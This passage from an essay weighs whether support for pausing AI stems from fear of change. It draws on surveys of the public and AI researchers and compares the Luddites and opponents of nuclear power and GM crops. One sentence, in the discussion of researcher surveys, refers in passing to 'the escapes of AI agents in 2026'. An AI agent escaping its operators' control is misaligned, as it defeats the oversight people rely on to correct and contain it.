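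It is harder to tell whether such fears would fade, because so much of the news about AI in 2026 has been alarming. One way to find out would be to revisit people who took a public position earlier. James Koppel, who signed the 2023 letter, thought systems more powerful than GPT-4 weren't safe to develop. Companies have since released many of them, and none has caused the extinction he feared. That is weak evidence about superintelligence, but it should have made him less afraid of systems only somewhat stronger than GPT-4.

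Even a fitting fear is too imprecise to settle some decisions, which also require an estimate of the risk. Picturing the death of your children probably feels much the same whether the chance is 1% or 10%. But in the invented example of option value, pausing was far better than building when the risk was 10%, and it would be slightly worse if the risk were 1%.

Too little fear can also be a problem. A person might accept that the chance of extinction is 10% and keep working as though it were zero. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki as writing that an all-out race looks absurd to anyone who "internalizes the seriousness of the stakes". He seems to mean more by "internalizes" than knowing the figures.

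Jacob Coxon spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic before he resigned in September 2026. In a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he wrote that many senior people choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express fear in private. This is one man's account of his colleagues, but if he is right, some of the people who know the technology best are more frightened than their public statements suggest.

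### What happens when people hear the arguments

If people's views of AI's danger only expressed dread, an hour of argument should not change them much. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports on the audience at an event at Harvard University in March 2026. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes on why advanced AI threatens everyone. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions at the end.

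About 180 people came, and 89 answered the same questions before and afterwards. They estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power if nobody outside the companies intervened. They chose from seven ranges, and the median answer rose from 40–60% to 60–80%. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people (54) gave the same answer both times, while 29 gave a higher answer afterwards and 6 gave a lower one.

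Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 who had previously heard a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it.

Before a talk about AI killing everyone, attendees who knew little about the arguments were about as worried as those who knew a lot. This counts against Hanson's idea that ignorance increases fear, although everyone there had chosen to attend. Afterwards, those who knew little were more worried than the experts, which could support his idea. The less informed may have learned something the experts already knew, or they may have been more easily swayed by a vivid speaker.

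The event had no comparison group, so some of the rise could have come from pressure to agree with the speaker. Kestin and Soares also did not ask how frightened people felt or whether they wanted a pause. A better experiment would randomly assign people to hear good arguments that AI is dangerous, good arguments that it isn't, or a talk about something else, and then ask how afraid they are, how great they think the risk is, and whether they support a pause. The group that heard the reassuring arguments would be the most informative, because if people's fear follows the evidence, it should fade in that group, and support for a pause should fall with it.

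Bullock and colleagues linked perceived risk to support for slowing or banning AI, but they asked how likely AI was to cause harm. Their results can't show whether two people with the same estimate want different policies because one is more afraid.

### When worry leads to support for military AI

People who see danger in AI don't always want less of it. In January 2026, Ipsos surveyed 1,000 people in each of nine countries, including China, Germany and the United States, for the paper *Beyond Killer Robots*. Respondents rated on a seven-point scale how appropriate they found six military uses of AI, from analysing satellite images to destroying enemy units without human intervention. They also rated the risk that AI would take jobs, manipulate voters, reduce people's control over their lives, and threaten humanity's existence.

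Before collecting the data, the researchers predicted that people who saw more risk would be less supportive of military AI, but they found the reverse. Among people with similar views on AI's benefits, military force and several other matters, each extra point of perceived risk went with 0.10 points more support. The link was much smaller than the one for perceived benefits (0.45), but it was just as positive for the fully autonomous weapon, the least popular of the six.

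One explanation the researchers suggest is a security dilemma. People who think AI is dangerous because it is powerful may also expect other countries to build military AI, and conclude that their own country needs it too. Another explanation is that the risk questions partly measure how important people think AI is. Someone who expects AI to have enormous effects, both good and bad, might rate it as very risky and still want the army to have it. The researchers connect this second explanation with the affect heuristic, since people may judge a complicated technology by their overall attitude to it. But in its usual form the heuristic predicts that people who see high risks will like a technology less, which doesn't fit this result well.

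Agreement bias could also have contributed. The researchers had also expected confidence in international rules to lower support for military AI, but it too was associated with an increase, of 0.10. A survey taken at one time can't show which explanation is right.

If the security dilemma is part of the answer, fear of AI can make people want to win the race as well as to stop it. Fear alone would then not explain support for a pause. Supporters must also believe that a pause would make them safer, for instance because rival countries would join it. Not everyone who works on national security favours racing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), a survey supported by the Future of Life Institute, found that most of the national-security experts put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate for global leadership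 in AI.

### Researchers' own estimates

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al.) surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023, all of whom had published at leading AI venues. Some were asked for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, and half of them answered 5% or more. The average was 16.2%, because a minority gave much higher figures.

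Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was one of roughly 20,000 people invited to take the survey, but he declined. He said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many of the questions came from an "AI-doomer" perspective. If others declined for the same reason, people worried about AI are overrepresented in the results.

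O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers to name the one thing that worried them most, without suggesting answers. Only 3% named existential risk and 4% named alignment or control, while 11% named malicious use and 9% named misinformation. O'Donovan and colleagues see this as a corrective to the attention that existential risk receives. But a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry more about misinformation, which is already happening. Fewer than one in twelve of the people invited replied, and the survey took place two years before the escapes of AI agents in 2026.

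Researchers who know most about safety may also be the most concerned. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) found that 78% of AI experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and that the least concerned experts were the least familiar with basic ideas in AI safety. This finding, like the results of the knowledge test in the Future of Life Institute's poll, is the opposite of what we would expect from Hanson's account of ignorance. However, people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety, which could also explain the pattern.

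More recent forecasts depend heavily on how fast AI improves. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports experts' estimates of the chance that, by 2100, AI will directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median estimate was 2% if progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. So a person can be five times as worried about rapid progress as about slow progress without particularly disliking change.

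| Who gave the estimate | When | What they estimated | Answer | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | October 2023 | Extinction or severe, permanent disempowerment | Median 5%, average 16.2% | Grace and colleagues |
| Harvard audience, before the talk | March 2026 | The same, if companies proceed largely unimpeded | Median 40–60% | Kestin and Soares |
| AI experts | May–June 2026 | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people, by 2100 | 2% with slow progress, 10% with rapid | Forecasting Research Institute |
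| US adults | September 2026 | Risk that advanced AI eventually destroys humanity | 63% say at least moderate | The Express Tribune |

The public's answer suggests far more alarm than the researchers', but "moderate" has no fixed probability. A researcher who thinks there is a 5% chance of extinction might well call that a moderate or significant risk.

The public thinks a smaller AI disaster is less likely than experts do. The Forecasting Research Institute asked both groups about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median expert gave it a 62% chance and the median member of the public 35%. Forecasters most often expected cyberattacks or errors in critical infrastructure, undramatic hazards of the kind that Slovic's work suggests people overlook. The public also expects slower AI progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts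 and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert expected AI to reliably complete eight-hour software tasks by 2030, and the median member of the public expected this by 2037.

Most Americans who want AI to slow down therefore don't seem to have reached that view by exaggerating what it will soon be able to do. Hanson could reply that if people expect less from AI than experts do and are still more cautious, their caution must come from something other than their forecasts. The public was more cautious in 2024, at least about AI with feelings. Dreksler and colleagues found that 41% of American adults, but only 17% of AI researchers, said developers should never choose to build it. But people who don't work in AI also have less to lose from a restriction, and researchers may since have moved closer to the public's view. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems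 and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development.

People who agree on the level of risk can still support opposite policies. Koppel thinks nobody should pursue AI if it has even a 1% chance of wiping out humanity, a fifth of the median researcher's estimate in 2023. According to an updated version of *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), Sam Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have mentioned chances of about 10% to 25%, and their companies have kept building it. Fear may explain some of that difference, but some of it comes from disagreement about how much risk is worth taking and whether one company stopping would reduce it.

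## The same charge against Luddites and opponents of nuclear power and GM crops

Hanson treats alarm about AI as one case of the fear of change that he says most people have always had. About fifty years ago, he says, the public thought it could see a nuclear future unusually vividly and "basically voted no". Other critics cite an older example, the Luddites, whose name is now an insult for people who dislike new technology. *Get with the times* (Bowman, 2026), an article on the word's history for the American broadcaster NPR, appeared under a photograph of a protester outside OpenAI calling for a pause.

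If fear of change drove earlier movements against technology, it is more likely to be driving the movement to pause AI. Historians, economists and psychologists have studied three of these earlier movements: the machine-breakers of early industrial England, opponents of nuclear power, and opponents of genetically modified (GM) crops.

### Luddites and machine-breakers

In 1786, well before the Luddites, Yorkshire cloth workers petitioned against scribbling machines, which prepared wool for spinning. They reckoned that one machine running day and night did the work of twenty men and needed only eight to run it, so each machine put twelve men out of work. There were 170 machines south-west of Leeds and perhaps as many again elsewhere, which left about 4,000 men without a living. People had told them to learn another trade. They asked who would feed their families while they did, and what would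 happen if another machine had taken the new trade by the time they learned it.

The petitioners also predicted that the machines would depopulate the country and ruin its trade, and they were badly wrong. But they gave figures for a loss they had already suffered, and hardly anything in the petition suggests they objected to the machines for being new.

The Luddites began breaking knitting frames in Nottinghamshire in 1811, in the name of a mythical General Ludd. The framework knitters' *A Luddite Manifesto in Nottinghamshire, 1812* announced that they would destroy frames that made shoddy goods, frames whose owners paid less than the agreed rates, and frames whose owners didn't pay the workmen in proper coin. A Nottingham magistrate gave much the same explanation in a letter to the government, reproduced in The National Archives' *Why did the Luddites protest?*. He wrote that in many places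 a fifth of the frame workers had been out of work, that some hosiers had taken advantage of this to cut their rates, and that resentment of those hosiers had been "the leading feature" ever since. The frame-breakers seldom touched other property, and when one of them carried off some cloth during a raid, somebody returned it the next day.

Not every attack fits this account. In January 1812, masked men broke five frames in the workshop of George Ball, a knitter near Nottingham, although a reward poster described all five as working at the full price. In Yorkshire, the target was the machinery itself. One night in March, thirty or more men with blackened faces broke into a cloth-dresser's house, destroyed ten pairs of shears and a brushing machine, and threatened to blow the place up if they ever found machinery there again.

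The historian Hobsbawm (1952), in *The machine breakers*, argued that much of the wrecking was "collective bargaining by riot". Knitters worked in scattered cottages and had no strike fund, so an ordinary strike was hard to organise and easy to break, but nobody willing to work for less could use a smashed frame. Weavers, miners and sailors had used such methods for a century, and they burned haystacks and cut up cloth as readily as they broke machines, depending on what would hurt the employer most.

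Hobsbawm accepted that some workers opposed new machines as such, but he thought they were fairly selective about which ones. Rioters in Lancashire in 1778–80 spared spinning jennies with 24 spindles or fewer, which a family could use at home, and destroyed the larger ones, which were suitable only for factories. Printers put up little resistance to power presses, which didn't threaten their position, but fought the later typesetting machines that did. The silk weavers of Spitalfields in London rioted against machines in 1675, people wearing printed calico in 1719, and immigrants working for low pay in 1736. All three riots were about the price of the weavers' labour, though only the first was about technology.

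Hobsbawm was a Marxist who set out to defend the machine-breakers' reputation, and he chose his own examples. A useful check on his account is a good statistical study of the "Captain Swing" riots of 1830–32, in which farm labourers burned barns and broke threshing machines across England.

Threshing, or beating grain out of its husks, was slow work by hand. It lasted through the winter, when farms had little other work, and could provide up to half of a labourer's winter income. In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) used newspaper advertisements and farm surveys to find out which of 9,674 parishes had threshing machines by 1830. Riots broke out in 13.6% of the parishes without a recorded machine and 26.1% of those with one. Winter unemployment was also higher where the machines had spread (7.6% against 5.5%), while summer unemployment, when nobody was threshing, was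 no different.

These figures alone don't prove that the machines caused the riots. Farmers who expected trouble may have avoided buying one, or the parishes that bought them may have differed in some other way. Caprettini and Voth therefore looked at the soil. Early machines were worth using only on wheat, which was hard to grow on Britain's heavy clay, so clay parishes had less reason to buy them. If clay affected rioting only through the machines, any difference in rioting between clay parishes and the rest must be due to the machines.

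A parish that was all clay had on average 0.033 fewer recorded machines and 0.214 fewer riots than a parish with no clay. Dividing the difference in riots by the difference in machines gives about 6.5 riots per recorded machine. That is too large to take literally, because the newspapers missed most of the machines. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but only 36 of those parishes had ever appeared in an advertisement for one, so each recorded machine probably represents several. The direction of the effect is more trustworthy than its size, partly because clay had no clear relation to unrest before 1830, when the machines were rarer.

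The results so far would look the same whether labourers rioted because the machines took their wages or because they hated machines. But Caprettini and Voth also found that the link between machines and riots was only about a third as strong in parishes close to a manufacturing town, where a man who lost his threshing work could look for another job. The link was stronger where landowners had enclosed most of the common land, so labourers could no longer graze a cow or a few sheep there. These comparisons are weaker evidence because they don't use the soil method. Still, if labourers had simply been afraid of the new, those near the factories should have been more upset.

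The charge of fearing change mostly fails for the machine-breakers, and their critics at the time didn't make it. In a Manchester handbill of March 1812, "An Old Weaver" compared the rioters to ferrymen who rioted when a new bridge over the Thames took their customers. Since nearly everyone gained from cheap goods, he asked, "what right have those few to complain?" He was accusing them of selfishness, which concedes that they had something to lose.

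People can resist a change for good reasons and leave everyone else poorer, so Hanson could still say that it would have been a disaster if the machine-breakers had won. They did win more than people tend to remember. Hobsbawm thought the farm labourers were the most successful wreckers, because threshing machines never returned on the old scale. An earlier version of *Rage Against the Machines* reported that, in the riot areas, farmers adopted new technology and inventors patented it more slowly for decades afterwards.

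### Nuclear power

Hanson's remark about nuclear power is only half right as history. Californians did vote on it in June 1976, but about two-thirds of them rejected a ballot measure that would have severely restricted reactors. Voters in six other states rejected similar measures that November. In American polls, supporters of new reactors generally outnumbered opponents until the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, in 1979. Opposition grew again after the explosion at Chernobyl in 1986, and Italians voted against nuclear power the following year. Austria fits Hanson's account better. In 1978, before either accident, Austrians voted by a margin of less than one percentage point not to switch on a reactor they had already built.

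Most of the public seems to have turned against nuclear power after something went wrong. They may still have been reacting partly to how vivid the event was, since Three Mile Island killed nobody as far as anyone knows, and an engineer could have taken it as evidence that the containment worked. It is similarly hard to separate fear from information in people's reactions to ChatGPT, which frightened and informed them at the same time.

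Opponents of nuclear power worried about more than accidents. Winegrowers at Wyhl, in south-west Germany, occupied the site of a planned reactor in 1975, partly because they thought vapour from its cooling towers would harm their vines. Others asked what would happen to the waste. American campaigners pointed out that in 1957 Congress had capped the industry's liability for an accident, because insurers wouldn't cover it in full. That cap is a problem for Hanson's argument that liability will make AI companies careful, because the argument depends on governments not capping those companies' liability too.

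People also had rational grounds to distrust official reassurances about nuclear power. In the United States, the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety until 1975. The British government withheld the full report on the 1957 reactor fire at Windscale, and the Soviet government said nothing about Chernobyl until Swedish instruments had detected the radiation.

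People linked nuclear power with nuclear weapons partly because they wrongly pictured a power station exploding like an atomic bomb. But a country can extract plutonium for bombs from used reactor fuel. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, so people who said that civilian reactors would help weapons to spread had a good example.

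Research on opponents' motives suggests that fear plays a large part. *What lies beneath?* (Royzman, Cusimano and Leeman, 2017), a paper mainly about GM food, cites work from the 1980s in which a major source of fear among opponents of new nuclear plants was the possibility of unknown and catastrophic risks. This fear combines a specific harm (catastrophe) with something closer to Hanson's idea (the unknown), so we can't tell from it how opponents would have felt about an equally unfamiliar power station that couldn't melt down.

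Opponents of nuclear power went wrong in comparing it with other fuels. Our World in Data, a research group at Oxford, estimates that coal kills about 25 people per terawatt-hour of electricity, mostly through air pollution, and that nuclear power kills about 0.03, even counting Chernobyl and the 2011 Fukushima accident. A terawatt-hour is roughly what 150,000 Europeans use in a year, so a town of that size would have about 25 early deaths a year if it ran on coal and about one every thirty years if it ran on nuclear power.

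The NASA scientists Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated in 2013 that nuclear power had already prevented about 1.8 million deaths by replacing fossil fuels. When Germany began closing its reactors after Fukushima, its coal and gas plants replaced much of the lost power. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha estimated that the closures cost billions of euros a year, most of it from deaths caused by dirtier air.

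Frightened voters are only partly to blame for this. American utilities were cancelling reactors by the mid-1970s because construction costs had soared and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than they had forecast. Many opponents also wanted solar power or less wasted energy, rather than more coal. But many countries burned coal instead, and people accepted it fairly calmly because they were used to it and it killed a few people at a time. Hanson's charge is right in that opponents judged a new danger much more severely than an old one that was far worse. But they weren't just afraid of change, since they feared a specific kind of disaster, and one happened at Chernobyl.

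### Genetically modified crops

A GM crop has genes that scientists have altered directly instead of by breeding. Opponents have argued that GM food might be unhealthy, that the plants might harm wildlife or spread, and that a few companies would control the world's seeds. By 2015 the European Union had extensively restricted these crops, and eight of its members had used a special clause to ban particular ones.

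Most scientists don't share the worry that GM food harms health. In a 2015 American survey, 88% of scientists thought GM food was safe to eat, compared with 37% of the public, the widest gap on any subject in the survey, including climate change and evolution. Unlike labourers in 1830, who could count their lost wages, the opponents of GM food also didn't have much to lose. No one has shown that eating it leaves shoppers any worse off.

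Scott, Inbar and Rozin (2016) wanted to know whether risk was any part of why people opposed GM food. They asked a sample of Americans questions that other psychologists later adapted for AI, including whether genetic engineering of plants and animals should be prohibited "no matter how great the benefits and minor the risks". Of the 803 people who gave consistent answers, 64% were opposed. Scott and colleagues called 71% of these opponents absolutists because they agreed with that statement.

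They then described people eating GM food, such as a woman eating tomatoes with added genes that kept them fresh, and asked participants to rate their disgust from 1 to 9. Absolutists averaged 5.5, other opponents 4.4 and supporters 2.6. Absolutists were also more easily disgusted in general. Scott and colleagues concluded that arguments about risks and benefits would not sway many opponents, because their opposition wasn't based on them.

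Two details in the same paper weaken that conclusion. Participants answered the same questions about a way of fishing that kills dolphins, and 72% were absolutists about it. Fear of new fishing methods doesn't explain that, so the questions must measure strong disapproval of many kinds. Also, for three of the four foods, people were more disgusted when the eater didn't know the food was GM. Scott and colleagues suspected that participants were reacting to deception by the companies, which is an objection to the lack of consent more than to genetic modification.

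Royzman and his colleagues thought the emotion was fear and "disgust" was the wrong word for it. Because people call anything they dislike "disgusting", the researchers asked 130 students at the University of Pennsylvania to respond in more exact terms to seven unpleasant events, such as stepping in dog mess. Students more inclined to feel sick, gag or lose their appetite were no more likely to be absolutists about GM food (a correlation of 0.03), but those more inclined to feel "creeped out" were somewhat more likely to be (0.25). The researchers interpret being creeped out as unease about a threat that might or might not be there.

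That is close to what Hanson has in mind, and an even closer match is that the same students who wanted an absolute ban on GM food also tended to want one on nuclear power and on embryonic stem cell research. Students who scored high on traditionalism, a measure of attachment to established ways, were more likely to want all three bans (a correlation of 0.39). Hanson's explanation predicts this general wariness, but nobody has yet looked for it among supporters of a pause. However, the correlation accounts for only about 15% of the differences between people, the sample was small, and religious objections to stem cell research may explain some of the link with traditionalism.

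Inbar and Scott (2018), in *People respond to GM food with disgust more than fear*, replied that disgust is a response to contamination of any kind, not only to things in the mouth, and that "creeped out" is a strange measure of fear when the question is about cockroaches and open sores. They also had data from 1,559 Americans, French and Germans, who chose the face that best matched their reaction to someone eating GM food. For a GM apple, 23% chose the disgusted face and 19% the frightened one; for GM salmon, 31% and 20%. The rest, about half or more in each case, chose an angry or a neutral face. Royzman's group answered with new data, in which most people felt worry and suspicion and almost nobody felt disgust.

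Whether opponents are really indifferent to harm matters more to Hanson's argument than which emotion they feel, since people can feel either about something harmless. The psychologists Kurt Gray and Chelsea Schein reanalysed the 2016 data in *No Absolutism Here* (2016) and reported that perceived harm explained 30 times as much of the absolutists' moral judgements as disgust did, though Scott and colleagues rejected the calculation.

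Royzman and his colleagues then examined the key question itself in five studies, reported in *Is Opposition to Genetically Modified Food "Morally Absolutist"?* Most supposed absolutists either hadn't understood the question or couldn't answer it in the sense intended. As with AI, people who are sure of a danger may not accept that the risks could be minor. Once the psychologists had explained the question and excluded people who couldn't answer it properly, almost no absolutists remained. When they helped opponents imagine a world in which GM food was safe and useful, most were willing to welcome it in that world.

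Inbar, Scott and Rozin (2025) maintain their position in *Moral Opposition to Genetically Engineered Food*, which surveyed 1,599 people and classified 81% of American opponents, 87% of German opponents and 93% of French opponents as insensitive to consequences. These opponents were also less willing to eat GM food and more willing to campaign against it, which suggests that their answers reflect real attitudes. But people who are convinced of a danger would behave in the same way, and surveying more people doesn't help if they misunderstand the question.

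The evidence on knowledge is more damaging to the opponents. In 2019 Philip Fernbach, Nicholas Light and three colleagues published a set of surveys on GM food. They asked 501 Americans how strongly they opposed it and how well they thought they understood it, then gave them 15 true-or-false statements about science, such as "Electrons are smaller than atoms". The more strongly people opposed GM food, the lower they scored and the higher they rated their own understanding. The strongest opponents scored about 8 points lower than people at the other end of the seven-point opposition scale, on a test that ran from −45 to 45, and rated their understanding about one and a half points higher out of seven.

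Fernbach and his colleagues found a similar pattern for gene therapy, but not a reliable one for climate change. In an older survey of 25 European countries, stronger opponents of GM food knew significantly less about genetics in 20 of them. When the psychologists asked opponents for their main reason, 73% gave food safety and health, and extreme opponents were more likely than moderate ones to do so. This weakens the defence that opponents may care about farming or corporate power, concerns to which knowledge of basic science is irrelevant.

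Contrary to Fernbach's result, *Examining the Gap between Science and Public Opinion about Genetically Modified Food* found that people who believed they knew more were more likely to accept that GM food is safe. *People with more extreme attitudes towards science have self-confidence in their understanding* links unjustified confidence to strong attitudes about science in general, so such confidence may come with any firm opinion. Light has since found overconfidence among people who reject the scientific consensus on eight issues, including nuclear power, according to Portland State University's *Overconfidence bolsters anti-scientific views, new PSU study finds*.

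Of the three movements, the charge fits opponents of GM crops best. They had little to lose, most scientists disagreed with them, the most determined knew least, and some were uneasy about other technologies too. Still, "fear of change" isn't quite the right name for their opposition. If Royzman's later studies are right, most opponents were mistaken about a specific harm and would have stopped opposing GM crops if they had stopped believing in it.

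Such mistakes also do harm. Scientists developed "golden rice" to supply the vitamin A that many children in poor countries lack. Opponents of GM crops, who felt uneasy about the rice but mostly did not need it themselves, have fought hard to keep it from farmers in those countries.

### Two explanations that don't rely on fear of change

Martin Bauer, a social psychologist at the London School of Economics, has compared resistance to a new technology with pain. Pain makes a patient stop and look for a problem, though it doesn't identify the problem and occasionally there isn't one. A person who couldn't feel pain would soon be badly hurt. Bauer argues that resistance can likewise draw attention to faults that a technology's promoters have missed or would rather ignore. The Yorkshire petitioners, for example, said that scribbling machines were leaving the cloth threadbare, a fault any merchant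 would have wanted to know about. Critics of the Atomic Energy Commission were right that one agency shouldn't both promote and regulate reactors, and Congress eventually broke it up.

In *Innovation and Its Enemies* (2016), Calestous Juma, who taught at Harvard, argued that people resist a technology when they expect to lose income, standing or a way of life while others benefit, and seldom just because it is new. They often argue about health or safety rather than these losses. American dairy farmers, for example, got governments to tax margarine and restrict its colour, supposedly to protect the public from fake butter.

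Bauer's view suggests that engineers should listen to the objectors and improve the technology, whereas Juma's suggests that governments should find out who is losing and help them. Both views can apply to the same movement, as they do to the Yorkshire petition. Neither easily explains the opposition to GM food. Scientists haven't found the fault that most opponents complained of, and shoppers weren't losing anything. Juma might add that shoppers weren't gaining much either, because early GM crops mainly helped farmers and seed companies.

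Opposition to AI data centres is a much simpler case. Devlin mentions people marching against data centres that would draw on public drinking water, and others object to the noise or to higher electricity bills. People raise similar local objections to quarries and airports. A company can often address them by using less water, paying for its own power or building somewhere else, and residents who are then satisfied were never objecting to AI. The AI Policy Institute's survey suggests that AI rules and job protections would win some opponents over. Others would still object, and a few may oppose data centres because blocking them is one of the only ways an ordinary person can slow AI down.

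### How supporters of a pause compare

None of the three movements clearly rejected a technology only because it was new. This makes it less safe to assume that supporters of an AI pause are doing so, though they differ from each of the earlier groups in important ways.

| Group | What they stood to lose | What they knew | What experts thought | What they demanded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-breakers | Wages and trades, often already gone | Their own trades well, the wider economy less well | Divided, with some support from the economist David Ricardo | Agreed rates of pay, or the removal of particular machines |
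| Opponents of nuclear power | Health and homes, if there was an accident | Some overconfidence among those who rejected the consensus | Most scientists in favour, but far from all | Anything from stricter rules to closing every reactor |
| Opponents of GM crops | Little that anyone has been able to show | Least among the strongest opponents | Overwhelming agreement that the food is safe | Labels, restrictions and bans |
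| Supporters of a pause | Jobs for some, and everyone's lives if the worst warnings are right | More caution among those who scored higher, in one poll | Deep disagreement, with many researchers worried | Anything from a six-month halt to a prohibition until AI is proven safe |

An illustrator who is losing commissions to AI is in much the same position as a farm worker who was losing threshing work to machines in 1830. Governments could help people like her without a pause. In a post for LSE, Caprettini and Voth suggest that governments should consider better welfare and more alternative work "instead of constraining the pace of technology adoption". These measures would not satisfy Koppel or Rehman, because nobody can compensate people for extinction.

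Supporters who fear a catastrophe are more like the opponents of nuclear power. They worry about an accident that may never happen, distrust the companies' reassurances, and see a connection with military power. They could also be making the same mistake. If a pause delayed treatments for cancer, the people who died as a result would be as hard to notice as the victims of coal smoke. The comparison with coal settles the argument about reactors because there are now decades of deaths to count on both sides and even the worst reactor accident had limits. Nobody can make that calculation for superintelligence, and a supporter of a pause would say that by the time anyone could, it might be too late.

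The evidence on knowledge so far points the opposite way from the GM case. In the Future of Life Institute's poll, people who scored highest on a test about AI were the most likely to want superhuman AI held back. Yet most of those who wanted this rated their own understanding as basic at best, so they seem, if anything, modest about what they know. The findings aren't strictly comparable, because the poll tested knowledge of AI and Fernbach's study tested knowledge of general science. The poll also combined people who would never allow superhuman AI with people who would wait for proof of safety. If any of them resemble the extreme opponents of GM food, they are probably among those who would never allow it.

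The groups differ most clearly in how far experts agree with them. ACSH, an American advocacy group, puts scientists' agreement at 98% on the safety of GM food and around 65% on nuclear power, and attributes the lower figure to nuclear power's trade-off between benefits and harms. There is no comparable consensus that advanced AI is safe. Many AI researchers take the risk of extinction seriously, and more than half of those in a recent survey favoured slowing or stopping the most advanced work. These researchers may be wrong, but a layperson can support a pause by deferring to people who know more, without being especially averse to change, whereas someone worried about GM food has to disregard nearly all scientists.

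The machine-breakers' demands were often so precise that an employer could meet them the same afternoon by paying the agreed rate. Supporters of a pause ask for something less definite, and California's experience with nuclear power shows that a pause with conditions instead of an end date can last for decades. The state's voters rejected a ballot measure against reactors in 1976, but that year its legislature prohibited new ones until the federal government approved a permanent way to dispose of the waste. The condition sounded reasonable, but nearly fifty years later the government still hadn't approved a method, and the prohibition was still in force. The superintelligence statement calls for broad scientific consensus on safety but doesn't specify who would decide when scientists had reached it.

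## What past false alarms show

Critics of a pause can cite many cases besides the Luddites, nuclear power and GM crops. People have also been alarmed about novels, comic books, radio and television, and most of those alarms now look silly. The critics infer that the alarm about AI is probably another technology panic. If people fear nearly every new technology, dangerous or not, that would support Hanson's premise that fear of change doesn't track danger.

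Nobody can yet know whether the alarm about AI will later look exaggerated. Any prediction that it will must rest on how earlier alarms turned out and how much they had in common with this one.

### Orben's cycle of panics

In 1941 the American paediatrician Mary Preston reported that more than half of the children she studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and at the cinema. She compared them to alcoholics. The psychologist Amy Orben uses this example in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020) to introduce a cycle of panics about technology that she thinks has repeated for about a century. She names it after Sisyphus, whom the Greek gods condemned to roll the same boulder uphill for ever.

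The cycle begins when a new technology takes up a lot of children's time. Adults tend to assume that the technology will change society by itself and that nobody can steer it, and they link it to a problem they already worry about, such as teenage violence. Editors, politicians and religious leaders then speak out.

In the second stage, politicians win attention by standing up to the companies, but they leave scientists to find the answers. In the third stage, scientists start almost from nothing because they have no theory to carry over from the last technology. They first ask whether the new one harms children in general, and only later ask which children it harms and which content is harmful. Researchers have asked nearly the same questions about addiction to radio, comics, television, video games and social media.

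In the fourth stage, the research comes too slowly to guide policy. Another technology arrives, people transfer their worries to it, and the cycle starts again.

This last stage makes the cycle a weaker reason to dismiss alarm about AI. Orben argues that panics usually end because people lose interest, and hardly ever because researchers have shown that the technology is safe. People were probably right to stop worrying about radio plays, but their loss of interest is weak evidence that the plays were harmless. Orben also writes that if truly harmful technologies aren't here yet, it is "just a matter of time until they are", and she wants better research partly so that governments can catch them before they become too entrenched to control.

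Her examples are also nearly all about media and young people. She notes that the critics in such panics tend to fear for other people, usually children, and seem unaffected themselves. That description fits a parent who worries about a teenager's attachment to a chatbot, but not Rehman, the PauseAI volunteer, who expects AI to kill her along with everyone else.

### From a list of panics to a base rate

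The best-known collection of old alarms is the Pessimists Archive, a website with clippings on subjects such as electricity, bicycles and lifts. Its creators think that reading about what alarmed earlier generations is the best cure for alarm about new technology. Jason Feifer (2018), who made a podcast of the same name with the writer Louis Anslow, concluded from years of reading such material that "the track record for technological fear-mongering is not strong". He allowed, however, that the fears about phones and social media might prove justified. The AI researcher Andrew Ng, in an endorsement on the Pessimists Archive newsletter's site, wondered whether statements about human extinction from AI would end up in the archive too.

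In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen cites Pessimists Archive to argue that every new technology that matters has set off a moral panic, and that AI has now set off a "full-blown" one. He concedes that many technologies have had bad outcomes and that a panic doesn't prove there is nothing to worry about. He objects that panic inflates what may be a legitimate concern until people can't deal with it sensibly. Apart from the history, he argues that AI can't want to kill anyone because it isn't alive.

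The historical argument is strongest as a base rate, which is how often something has happened in similar cases. Suppose that out of fifty widely feared technologies, two had proved as harmful as people expected. Someone who knew only that many people fear AI should then put the chance that it will prove as harmful as they expect at about 4%. Facts about AI could raise or lower that figure, but raising it very far would take strong evidence.

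Some sceptics use an even lower starting point. *Red teaming existential risk from AI* argues that estimates of the threat from technology should start from the base rate for human extinction, which is zero. But people could never observe any other rate, because nobody would be left to record humanity's extinction. Survival so far is also weak evidence that the risks were small. If each of fifty past inventions had carried a 2% chance of killing everyone, humanity would still have had a better than one in three chance of surviving them all.

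Even a low base rate may not rule out a pause. In the invented option-value example, pausing was better than building whenever the risk of disaster was above about 1.1%.

The 4% is made up, and nobody seems to have worked out the real figure. The post *Please someone make a dataset of supposed cases of tech* describes asking several people in AI safety for a dataset of past predictions of doom from new technology and finding none. Compiling one would require a fair sample of alarms, a definition of "proved harmful", and a reason to group AI with the other technologies.

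### Warnings that proved right

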